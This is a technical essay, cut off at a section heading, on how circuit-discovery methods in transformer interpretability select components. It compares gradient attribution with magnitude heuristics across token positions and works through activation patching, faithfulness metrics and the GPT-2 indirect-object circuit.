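# Single-position and distributed circuits: when the method of selecting components matters

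## Circuits, contrastive prompts and the rules for selecting components

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. Much of the work on language models involves finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on one narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A component is any part that a researcher can rank and select, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a feature that a second network has learned to extract from the activations (the numbers that the model's parts produce on a given input).

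In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the best-known example, a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. The model uses this circuit to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). They found the circuit by working backwards from the output by hand. Most later searches are automatic. A program scores every component and keeps those with the highest scores.

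The choice of score for selecting components therefore matters a good deal. Some scores use a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in an activation. Others use no gradient and favour the components whose activations change most between two prompts. One hypothesis is that the gradient helps mainly when the signal for the task is spread across several positions in the prompt.

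### How information moves inside a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each place in the sequence is called a token position. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps a separate running vector for each position, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of a vector representing the token and a vector representing its position. Every layer then reads the residual stream and adds to it, and all components communicate through these additions.

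Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The MLP block changes the vector at each position "without reference to other positions", as Arora (2022) writes in *Some intuitions about transformers*, though it can use information that attention has already brought there. Only attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the position's vector. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

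In language models of this kind, the MLP output at position *i* depends on the vector at *i* and on an attention output that draws only on positions up to *i* (notation from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, 2026). The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. So a fact from early in the prompt can influence the answer only if at least one attention head carries it forward, and changing a token cannot affect earlier positions. Both constraints limit where a signal can be.

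### One contrastive pair, step by step

A contrastive pair is a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in the detail under study and call for different answers. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the correct answer "John".

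A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The measure of success here is the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The subtraction cancels any effect that raises both scores equally, such as that of components that predict a name without favouring either one. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

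Activation patching then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the logit difference, which should now favour "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation (the output of one head at one position, say) with its stored clean value, and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Read off how far the logit difference has moved back towards the clean value.

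Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide that movement by the whole gap between the two prompts:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the clean prompt gives 3.5, the corrupted prompt gives −3.5 and the patched run gives −1.4. The patch has recovered 2.1 of the difference of 7 between the two prompts, an effect of 0.3.

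Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose the answer requires two heads, A and B, to work together. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still wrong, but breaking either head in the clean run loses it. If instead either head is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer and breaking one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore treat restoring as a test of sufficiency and breaking as a test of necessity. Exact patching is the standard for judging scores that need less compute, but that standard depends on the direction of patching.

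Comparing two prompts also reveals only what differs between them. The John and Mary pair can't show how the model predicts that a name comes next, because it predicts a name in both runs. Even small changes to the corruption matter. Repeating "Mary" instead of "John" changes both who the indirect object is and where that name stands in the first clause. Exchanging the two names throughout ("Mary and John … Mary") changes who the indirect object is but leaves it in second place, and it changes three tokens instead of one.

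### Why researchers rank components, and how they check the result

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation. Nanda's estimate for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small with 48 layers of 25 heads, implies 120,000 runs to test each head at each position of a 100-token prompt. A gradient approximation estimates all those scores with roughly the compute of four runs, about 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes the comparison is a bit unfair, since a sensible person would first patch each head at all positions together, then test separate positions only for the important heads. The number of connections is also large, on the order of 10,000 in GPT-2 small according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

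The usual shortcut is therefore to compute a quick score for each component, keep the *k* highest-scoring ones and check that selection properly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, ranks components on a training set of subject–verb agreement sentences, takes the top *k*, and evaluates the resulting circuit on held-out sentences for many values of *k*.

The check is faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the selected circuit is ablated, meaning overwritten with a value that lacks the relevant information. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, define it as

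$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model. The value can exceed 1, because some components push against the right answer and a circuit may leave them out. Mueller and colleagues compute *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a lucky cut-off does not decide which method wins.

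Faithfulness scores depend on how a study tests its circuits. The overwriting value can be zero, an average or the activation from another prompt, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing this value can reverse the ranking of methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that preserving all the outgoing connections of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Selection rules can therefore be compared within one study, under one test, but raw scores from different studies are hardly comparable.

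### Two separate decisions

A selection rule involves a choice about the gradient and a choice about positions, and it is easy to run them together.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) has a plain account of what the gradient contributes. A neuron scores high under gradient attribution if its activation differs between the two prompts and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. A magnitude heuristic keeps the first criterion and drops the second: it ranks components by the size of the activation difference alone. (Gradient attribution multiplies the difference by the gradient to estimate the patching effect, and the estimate has errors of its own, for which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction.)

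A head or neuron operates at every position in the prompt, so it has one score per token. To rank components, the researcher needs a single number for each, and can either add up its scores or use only the score at one position, usually the last.

| | Summed over all positions | Read at one fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| **With a gradient** | Activation difference times gradient, added up over every token | The same product, at the last token only |
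| **Without a gradient** | Size of the activation difference, added up over every token | Size of the activation difference at the last token only |

Nanda's version of attribution patching belongs in the top left cell when it scores a whole head, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes adding over positions as common practice in automatic methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* belongs in the top right because it computes gradient scores for neurons at the final prompt token. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), a study of a model that fails at a number comparison when the prompt uses a chat format, belongs in the bottom right. The researchers subtracted each neuron's activation in the good state from its activation in the bad state at the final token, and kept the eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 with the largest positive difference.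 A method that did the same subtraction at every token would belong in the bottom left.

Much work falls between the table's columns. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses gradient scores at a named set of positions, which for IOI are the three names and the final token. Researchers who intervene directly also have to choose positions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures each head's necessity and sufficiency only at the position where the model predicts the verb. The bottom row also includes methods more sophisticated than ranking by size. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores components by how well their activation differences align with the direction that separates the two answers, also without using gradients.

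Haklay and colleagues give a reason to take the handling of positions as seriously as the scoring method. They ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for IOI, using gradient scores throughout and varying only how they handled positions. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, adding the signed scores cancels them out. Between a ranking that allows this cancellation and one that takes absolute values first, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections differed, compared with 3.9% when they repeated one method on different subsets of the data. Adding also favours connections with small effects at many positions over those with one large effect, and a test for this found a difference of 17.5%, compared with 3.6%.

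We can therefore learn very little from comparing two methods that differ in both their selection rule and the token positions they cover. If gradient attribution over all positions beats a magnitude heuristic at the last token, the improvement may come from the gradient or from the extra positions.

### Three meanings of "single-position"

"Single-position" can describe the prompts, the circuit or the scoring rule. Prompts are single-position if they differ at one token. A circuit is single-position if one position carries the causal effect, so that only patching there restores the answer. A scoring rule is single-position if the researcher reads the score at one position, whatever the model is doing at the others.

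A circuit can span more than one position even when the contrastive prompts differ at only one. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" one position forward, where a neuron combines it with "Peace". Changing only "Nobel" can therefore make the model fail at the position of "Peace".

Something similar happens in a real model with the John and Mary prompts, which differ only at the second subject. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the effect was at the second subject. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the final token without passing through any token in between. A fixed-position rule that covers only the final token would miss whatever the early heads do at the second subject.

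*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar sweep over 12 layers and 15 positions, but finds effects at more positions. The position of the indirect object's name has a positive effect throughout the network, while the subject's position has a large negative effect that fades by the middle layers. The final token becomes the active site by layers 10 and 11. Since a changed token cannot affect earlier positions, those prompts must have differed at or before the indirect object's name. The number of active positions in the IOI circuit therefore depends partly on which pair of prompts the researcher chose.

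The third meaning is independent of the other two. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda corrupted a single token but patched each head's output at all positions. For factual recall, they corrupted the whole subject, which can be several tokens long, and patched MLPs at the subject's last token only.

The hypothesis concerns the second meaning, in which a circuit is distributed if it has high spread, however many components it has. Spread is how evenly a circuit's causal effect is divided over token positions. For example, a circuit with one head that matters equally at ten tokens has high spread, while a circuit with twenty heads that all act at the last token has low spread.

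How widely an effect is spread across positions can apparently change within one model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) concerns a transformer for tables of data, not text. With one test sample, patching a single position out of 265 recovered the whole effect, and no other position recovered a meaningful amount. With 64 samples, none of 328 positions did. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the clean and corrupted outputs differed little in that setting, which left little to recover.

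### The hypothesis

At equal circuit size, and when both rules use the same token positions, gradient attribution selects more faithful circuits than a magnitude heuristic. The difference grows as the causal effect is spread more widely across positions, and is close to zero when one position accounts for nearly all of the effect.

This hypothesis is not obviously true. A neuron at the last token can change a lot between two prompts without influencing the answer, and a gradient should reveal that even when the spread is low. No known experiment both varies the spread and compares selection rules, so support for the hypothesis has to be inferred from studies that did one or the other.

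The claim would be weaker if gradients had an equally large advantage on low-spread tasks. It would also be weaker if a magnitude heuristic performed as well as gradients on high-spread tasks once it covered every position. In that second case, the problem with the simple rules would be their fixed position, which researchers could correct without computing a gradient.

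## Theory: when gradient and magnitude rankings agree

Gradient attribution and the magnitude heuristic both start from the difference in activations between the two prompts, and differ only in that gradient attribution also uses the gradient. Whether their rankings agree depends on how much the gradient varies across components and whether positive and negative scores cancel.

### From patching to a formula

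Let $a_{c,t}$ be the activation of component *c* at token position *t*. It is a vector for an attention head and a single number for a neuron. Patching replaces the corrupted value with the clean one, which changes the activation by

$$\Delta_{c,t} = a_{c,t}^{\text{clean}} - a_{c,t}^{\text{corrupted}}$$

With the corrupted prompt fixed, the logit difference *m* is a function of this one activation, because everything downstream follows from it. The function is curved, and finding its exact value at the clean activation takes another run of the model. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids that run by replacing the curve with its tangent at the corrupted value:

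$$m\left(a_{c,t}^{\text{corrupted}} + \Delta_{c,t}\right) - m\left(a_{c,t}^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \approx g_{c,t} \cdot \Delta_{c,t}, \qquad g_{c,t} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{c,t}}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The left side is the exact patching effect, before division by the gap between the two prompts. (That division scales every score equally, so it can't change a ranking.) The right side multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. To score a whole component, the researcher adds over positions. The magnitude heuristic does the same with the size of the difference alone:

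$$S_{\text{grad}}(c) = \sum_t g_{c,t} \cdot \Delta_{c,t} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{mag}}(c) = \sum_t \lVert \Delta_{c,t} \rVert$$

Gradient attribution takes little compute because one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients during training) returns $g_{c,t}$ for every component at every position. The calculation uses two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, which Nanda counts as about two more forward passes.

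Scores can be added over positions because the estimate is linear. For the same reason, the scores of the heads in one attention layer add up to the layer's score. Scores can't be added across layers in this way. A layer 7 head's score already includes its effect through the heads in layer 8, so adding the two layers' scores would count that effect twice.

The gradient can also be computed on the clean prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) does this to estimate what happens when a corrupted activation replaces a clean one. The formula has the same form, but the gradient may differ, so the two versions can rank components differently where the model is strongly nonlinear between the two prompts.

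### The condition for agreement

The product of two vectors depends on their lengths and on the angle θ between them:

$$g_{c,t} \cdot \Delta_{c,t} = \lVert g_{c,t} \rVert \, \cos\theta_{c,t} \, \lVert \Delta_{c,t} \rVert = \kappa_{c,t} \, \lVert \Delta_{c,t} \rVert$$

Here κ is the sensitivity, the change in the logit difference per unit of change in the activation. It combines the size of the gradient with its alignment to the activation difference. If κ is the same for every component at every position, the gradient score is κ times the magnitude score, so the two rankings are identical.

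The gradient and magnitude rankings can also agree under a weaker condition. Suppose two components act at the same position, and the first's activation changes three times as much as the second's. The magnitude heuristic ranks the first higher. Gradient attribution does too, unless the second's sensitivity is more than three times the first's. So the magnitude ranking is a good substitute when activation differences vary a lot between components and sensitivities vary little.

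For a neuron, alignment is a sign that shows whether the change in the neuron raises or lowers the logit difference. A magnitude heuristic can't distinguish the two. This doesn't affect the order if the researcher ranks gradient scores by absolute value, but it does if the researcher keeps only the highest positive scores.

### Late components and direct logit attribution

Sensitivities are most likely to be similar among components that write to the last position near the end of the model. The reason is the way a transformer computes its logits. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, set out the algebra while looking for heads that favour a user's instruction over a conflicting system instruction. The logit for a token *y* is $r_y \cdot h_T$, where $h_T$ is the final residual vector at the last position *T*, and $r_y$ is the token's row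 in the unembedding matrix, which converts vectors into scores. If one ignores layer normalization, $h_T$ is the sum of the last token's embedding and everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks have written at that position. The logit difference is then a sum as well, with one term per component:

$$m = u \cdot e_T + \sum_c u \cdot w_c, \qquad u = r_{\text{Mary}} - r_{\text{John}}$$

In this formula, $e_T$ is the embedding, $w_c$ is what component *c* wrote, and $u \cdot w_c$ is the component's direct logit attribution. When no later component reads what *c* wrote, this direct contribution is its entire effect, and the gradient is exactly *u* for every such component. In this case, gradient attribution reduces to direct logit attribution applied to the difference between the two prompts.

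Layer normalization complicates this a little because it rescales the residual vector to a standard size before the unembedding. If the researcher treats the scale as a constant, it multiplies every component's term by the same number and doesn't change their order. Differentiating through the scale is riskier because normalization undoes any change parallel to the residual vector, so such a change has a gradient of zero. Nanda expected gradient estimates for the whole residual stream to be nearly perfect close to the final layer, but found them poor for this reason.

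When components share a gradient, its size is the same for all of them, but their changes can still align with it differently. Two late heads can change by the same amount while one writes along *u* and the other at right angles to it, and only the first affects the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) give an example in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, where the model must answer "Yuki" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes almost nothing in the direction of the answer, while another puts only 8% there and adds 1.3 to the answer's logit.

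To test how much this matters, they also ranked heads in six models either by the attention paid to the relevant sentence or by the projection of each head's output onto the answer direction. They then disabled the top heads and scored the answers by their overlap with the correct text. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled. Disabling 50 heads lowered the score to 0.000 with the projection ranking and 0.148 with the attention ranking. The two rankings did about equally well on two other models, and the order reversed in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118 with the attention ranking and only to 0.369 with the projection ranking. Attention weight isn't the same as activation size, so this is an indirect test of the magnitude heuristic, but it suggests that alignment varies among the heads of real models, even near the output.

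A selection rule can account for alignment without using gradients. *Circuit Fingerprints* compares activation differences with the direction between the two answers. It selected the same critical IOI heads in layers 9 to 11 as a gradient method, and the signal was strongest at the final token, where the algebra predicts that the two methods agree on these components.

Direct logit attribution leaves out all components before the last position because they have no direct effect on the output, as Kramár and colleagues point out. It can also mis-score late heads that act partly through other heads. Gema and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring heads with the top ten from activation patching, and the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

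### A worked example

Suppose four neurons all act at the last position, with activation differences of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the gradient is 0.5 for each. The magnitude heuristic ranks them in that order. Gradient attribution scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the ranking is the same.

Now take four components whose activity covers three positions. The gradients differ, and D changes in opposite directions at two positions.

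| Component | Difference × gradient | Magnitude, all positions | Gradient, all positions | Magnitude, last position | Gradient, last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 0.05 at position 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 × 0.8 at position 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 × 1.0 at position 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 × 0.5 at position 1, −3 × 0.5 at position 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| **Top two** | | A and D | B and C | D and C | C and D, tied in size |

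If the model is exactly linear and none of the four components feeds another, the full effect is 0.3 + 1.6 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.4. A circuit of B and C recovers 3.1 of this, a faithfulness of 91%. C and D recover 44%, and A and D recover 9%.

At the last position alone, adding a gradient doesn't change which pair a researcher would select. Extending the magnitude heuristic from the last position to all three makes it worse, because it brings in A, which changes a great deal at a position where the output hardly responds. Covering every position is therefore not enough to fix the heuristic in this example, but it would be if, for instance, every gradient were 0.5 and D were absent. Magnitude and gradient would then agree on A and B, and only the rules confined to the last position would miss them.

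The numbers were chosen to produce a gap between the rankings, and it is just as easy to produce one without any spread. If the first gradient in the example with four neurons at the last position is lowered from 0.5 to 0.05, the first neuron still has the largest activation difference, but its gradient score falls from 2 to 0.2, and it drops from first to last in the gradient ranking.

Gradient and magnitude rankings can also agree when the causal effect is spread evenly across positions. If each neuron's original difference is divided equally among three positions, with a gradient of 0.5 at each, the gradient scores are still 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Magnitude gives the same order, whether the researcher adds up all three positions or uses only the last.

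So gradient attribution can have an advantage only if components' sensitivities differ in size or sign. Spread across positions is neither necessary nor sufficient for that advantage. The hypothesis therefore has to be an empirical claim that in trained models, components at different positions tend to differ more in sensitivity than components at the same position.

### Why sensitivity might vary more between positions

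There is a reasonable argument for that claim. A component at an earlier position can influence the answer only through attention heads that read from there. Zeng and colleagues split a head's direct contribution to a logit by source position, and each part is the attention weight on that position times a term for the content it supplies:

$$\text{contribution of position } t = \alpha_t \left( r_y^{\top} W_O \, v_t \right)$$

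The value vector $v_t$ holds the content that the head reads at position *t*, and $W_O$ converts this into what the head writes. If the attention weights stay fixed, a change in $v_t$ is scaled by $\alpha_t$ in the head's output. Suppose two neurons' outputs change by the same amount, one at a position that receives 50% of a later head's attention and the other at a position that receives 1%. If the head otherwise treats the two changes alike, the neurons' gradients along this route differ by a factor of 50. This difference doesn't arise for late components at the last position, because they write to the vector from which the model computes the logits.

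One weakness of this argument is that attention isn't the only source of variation. Neurons at one position can sit in different layers, feed different later components and write in different directions, as the Yuki example shows. Some earlier positions may also receive the same amount of attention. The algebra makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't determine how large the effect should be.

### Where the gradient misleads

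The gradient score, which the comparison so far has treated as correct, is only a linear estimate of the patching effect, and it can be badly wrong when patching changes an activation by a large amount. In Nanda's IOI experiments, the estimate was good for the outputs and internal activations of attention heads, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block, which in GPT-2 small appears to extend the token embedding. Tokens are separate points in embedding space, so the gradient at one token is a poor guide to the effect of switching to another.

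A component can have a large effect even when its gradient is zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) make this point about input tokens in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, and it also holds for components. The second-order term in the Taylor expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. When the gradient is zero, the whole effect comes from this curvature, which first-order attribution ignores.

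**Saturated attention.** An attention head compares a query vector at the position receiving information with a key vector at each position that might supply it. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score changes, flat at both ends. Suppose the clean prompt moves the score from −5 to 5. The weight rises from 0.007 to 0.993, an increase of 0.99. The slope at −5 is only 0.0066, so linear extrapolation from that point gives an increase of 0.07, about 15 times too small.

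The opposite error occurs when the starting point is in the steep middle. From 0 to 5, the tangent predicts an increase of 1.25, but the true increase is 0.49. Overestimates matter less in practice, because a researcher who patches the top candidates will discover that some of them do little, whereas a component with a falsely low score is never patched. Kramár and colleagues compared gradient ranks with true patching ranks in Pythia-12B on one pair of prompts about cities and countries. Many important components, especially queries and keys, ranked much too low by gradient.

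**Opposing routes.** A component can raise the logit difference directly and lower it through its effect on a later component. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. If the tangent overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that their correction for this problem helped most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, perhaps two opposing indirect routes.

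**Opposing positions.** Component D in the worked example scores 0 because +1.5 at position 1 cancels −1.5 at position 3. Unlike the other two failures, this one involves no approximation error. In a linear model, patching D at both positions would have no effect, so zero is the right score for D as a whole. That score is misleading only if the researcher wants to know where D matters, or could include D at one position but not the other.

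Taking absolute values before adding gives D a score of 3, the highest of the four, although including it everywhere adds nothing to the circuit. Kramár and colleagues avoid the choice by scoring each component separately at each position. For a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to score.

How often scores cancel across positions probably depends on the components. Nanda's results for IOI heads were much the same whether or not the scores were split by position, because each head acts mainly at one position. For connections in the same model, Haklay and colleagues found enough cancellation to change the ranking. Scores can also cancel between prompt pairs, such as when a head helps with one name and hurts with another, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair before averaging.

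Saturation complicates the hypothesis. If a component at an early position matters because it changes where a later head attends, its gradient has to pass through the softmax, and a saturated softmax can make that gradient inaccurate. Nanda therefore expects the gradient approximation to work best near the end of a circuit and worse where many steps build on one another. A distributed circuit may have more varied sensitivities, which hurts the magnitude heuristic, but it may also have less accurate gradients, and we can't tell from theory alone which matters more.

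Kramár and colleagues offer tentative evidence that gradient attribution still works when the corruption is not confined to one detail. When they paired two unrelated passages of text, it was only somewhat less efficient at finding the most important components. However, they compared it with less compute-intensive forms of patching, not with any method that ranks components by magnitude.

### Three repairs

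**AtP\*** (2024), Kramár and colleagues' version of gradient attribution, has a separate correction for each of the first two failures. For saturated attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly with the replacement query or key, then multiplies the true change in attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. In the example above, it would use the correct increase of 0.99 instead of the tangent's 0.07. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

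The second correction, GradDrop, deals with opposing routes. For each layer in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recomputes every score. If two routes nearly cancel, blocking the gradient through the layer that one of them uses exposes the other. It then sums the absolute values of the recomputed scores across layers and divides by the number of layers minus one.

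Suppose the component with a direct effect of 10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9 is in a 12-layer model, and the indirect route runs through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10. Dropping any of the ten uninvolved layers gives 0.1, and dropping the component's own layer gives 0. These estimates add up to 11, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 1. The score matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but it is ten times the original estimate of 0.1.

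GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer. For 12 layers, the total compute per prompt pair equals about 30 forward passes, compared with 4 for the plain method. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining GradDrop with the attention correction for a single pair of prompts. With many pairs, averaging already reduces the cancellation, so they suggest the attention correction alone for attention components and the plain method for neurons.

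**EAP-IG** (2024), short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, deals with flat regions by taking the gradient at several points. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in *K* steps, compute the gradient at each blend and use the average:

$$\text{score} = \Delta \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{x_k}, \qquad x_k = x^{\text{corrupted}} + \frac{k}{K}\left(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

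They apply this to connections, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the average gradient at the receiver's input. The attention example shows why averaging helps. With five steps, the slopes at −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 average 0.098. Multiplying this by the total change of 10 predicts an increase of 0.98, close to the true increase of 0.99.

Averaging also lets researchers measure success by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. On the clean prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the plain method would give every connection a score of 0. Averaging avoids this problem because the blended prompts have usable gradients.

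In theory, EAP-IG takes *K* times as much compute as plain gradient attribution, and Hanna and colleagues chose *K* = 5. The toy calculation makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it moves the attention score along a straight line. EAP-IG moves the input embeddings along a straight line, so activations deeper in the model can take a curved path between their two values. As Pramanik and colleagues note, integrated gradients in general depend on the path and the starting point, and can understate effects near sharp transitions. Hanna and colleagues also discuss a variant that interpolates the components' own outputs, which performed about as well but needs more compute as the model gets deeper.

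*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation and still multiplies it by the activation difference. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique that passes the output score back through the network, using a separate rule for each kind of layer. Several of these rules treat the troublesome part of a calculation, such as the scale in layer normalization or the attention weights, as a constant.

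GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLP blocks, multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. Near *x* = −0.75, the curve reaches its lowest point and its slope is almost zero, so a gradient passing back through it nearly vanishes. RelP instead treats the factor as a constant and uses Φ(−0.75), about 0.23, in place of the slope. RelP still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

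Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared plain gradient attribution and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by patching was 0.006 for plain gradient attribution and 0.956 for RelP. Ranking those MLP outputs by plain gradient attribution would have been close to arbitrary, so a magnitude heuristic could have beaten it, but that result would not be evidence about the value of a good sensitivity estimate.

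The gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because RelP freezes the attention weights, whereas AtP\* recomputes them. RelP therefore doesn't count a component's effect on where later heads attend. In IOI, the heads that copy a name use information from earlier heads about which name is duplicated to determine where they attend, so RelP would leave out that part of the earlier heads' effect. Circuits that carry information across several positions may rely on such steps more than once, and the method of estimating sensitivity could then determine whether the early heads are selected.

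## Circuits traced by hand: indirect objects, verb agreement and dates

We need circuits that researchers have traced component by component to learn how many token positions a trained model uses for a task, and what a rule confined to the last position would miss. Algebra alone doesn't answer these questions. The IOI circuit depends on attention heads at three positions. Subject–verb agreement depends mostly on two positions, and comparing dates needs at least two, even though the contrastive prompts in both tasks can differ at a single token.

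### Indirect objects

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as a simple procedure that finds the names, discounts any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They traced it with path patching, which changes only what one chosen receiver gets from a head and holds the other attention heads at their original values. This isolates the head's direct influence on that receiver, whereas ordinary activation patching changes what every later component receives from the head.

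In the order of computation, this is what happens in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

1. At "went", the token after the first "John", two previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 attend one position back. They leave a record at "went" that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", seven heads detect the repetition. Three duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 attend straight to the first "John". Four induction heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to "went" instead, which they can find because of the record there. Both groups appear to write down where the first "John" stood.
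3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend mainly to the second "John" and bring this information to the last position. It changes the queries of later heads, so that they attend less to "John".
4. Also at "to", three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads in layers 10 and 11 do the reverse, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Eight backup name-mover heads in layers 9 to 11 take over much of the work if the three name movers are missing.

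The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads, but each matters at only one position, so they make up only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

Nine of the 26 heads act before the last position, "to". A rule that uses only the activations at "to" can detect the other 17 if their outputs there change enough between the prompts. It also picks up the result of the earlier heads' work, because the S-inhibition heads move it to that position, but it attributes this result to the heads that moved the information rather than to those that detected the repetition.

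How much of the circuit lies at the last position depends on which heads one counts. Eight of the 17 heads there are backup heads, and Wang and colleagues call their choice of those eight arbitrary. They also tested a 13-head circuit with no backup or negative heads and only two each of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but it matched the model less well once they disabled further heads. Six of the smaller circuit's 13 heads act before the last position.

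The early heads also matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues disabled whole groups of heads within the 26-head circuit by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured the logit difference that was left:

| Heads disabled | Position | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.10 |
| Previous-token (2) | "went" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token (3) | Second "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction (4) | Second "John" | 0.97 |
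| S-inhibition (4) | Final "to" | 0.24 |
| Name-mover (3) | Final "to" | 2.11 |

Disabling the two heads at "went" removes 58% of the logit difference, disabling the duplicate-token heads removes 81%, and disabling the S-inhibition heads removes 92%. These add up to far more than 100% because each step depends on the one before it, so disrupting any step loses much of the signal. The name movers seem less important than they are because the backup heads take over when they are disabled. Such redundancy is a rival explanation for why selection rules do better on some tasks than on others.

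The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running. Disabling every MLP block after the first lowered the model's logit difference to −1.1, so neurons clearly contribute to the task. We don't know from this work at which positions they contribute, which matters because some magnitude heuristics rank neurons rather than heads.

### Verb agreement

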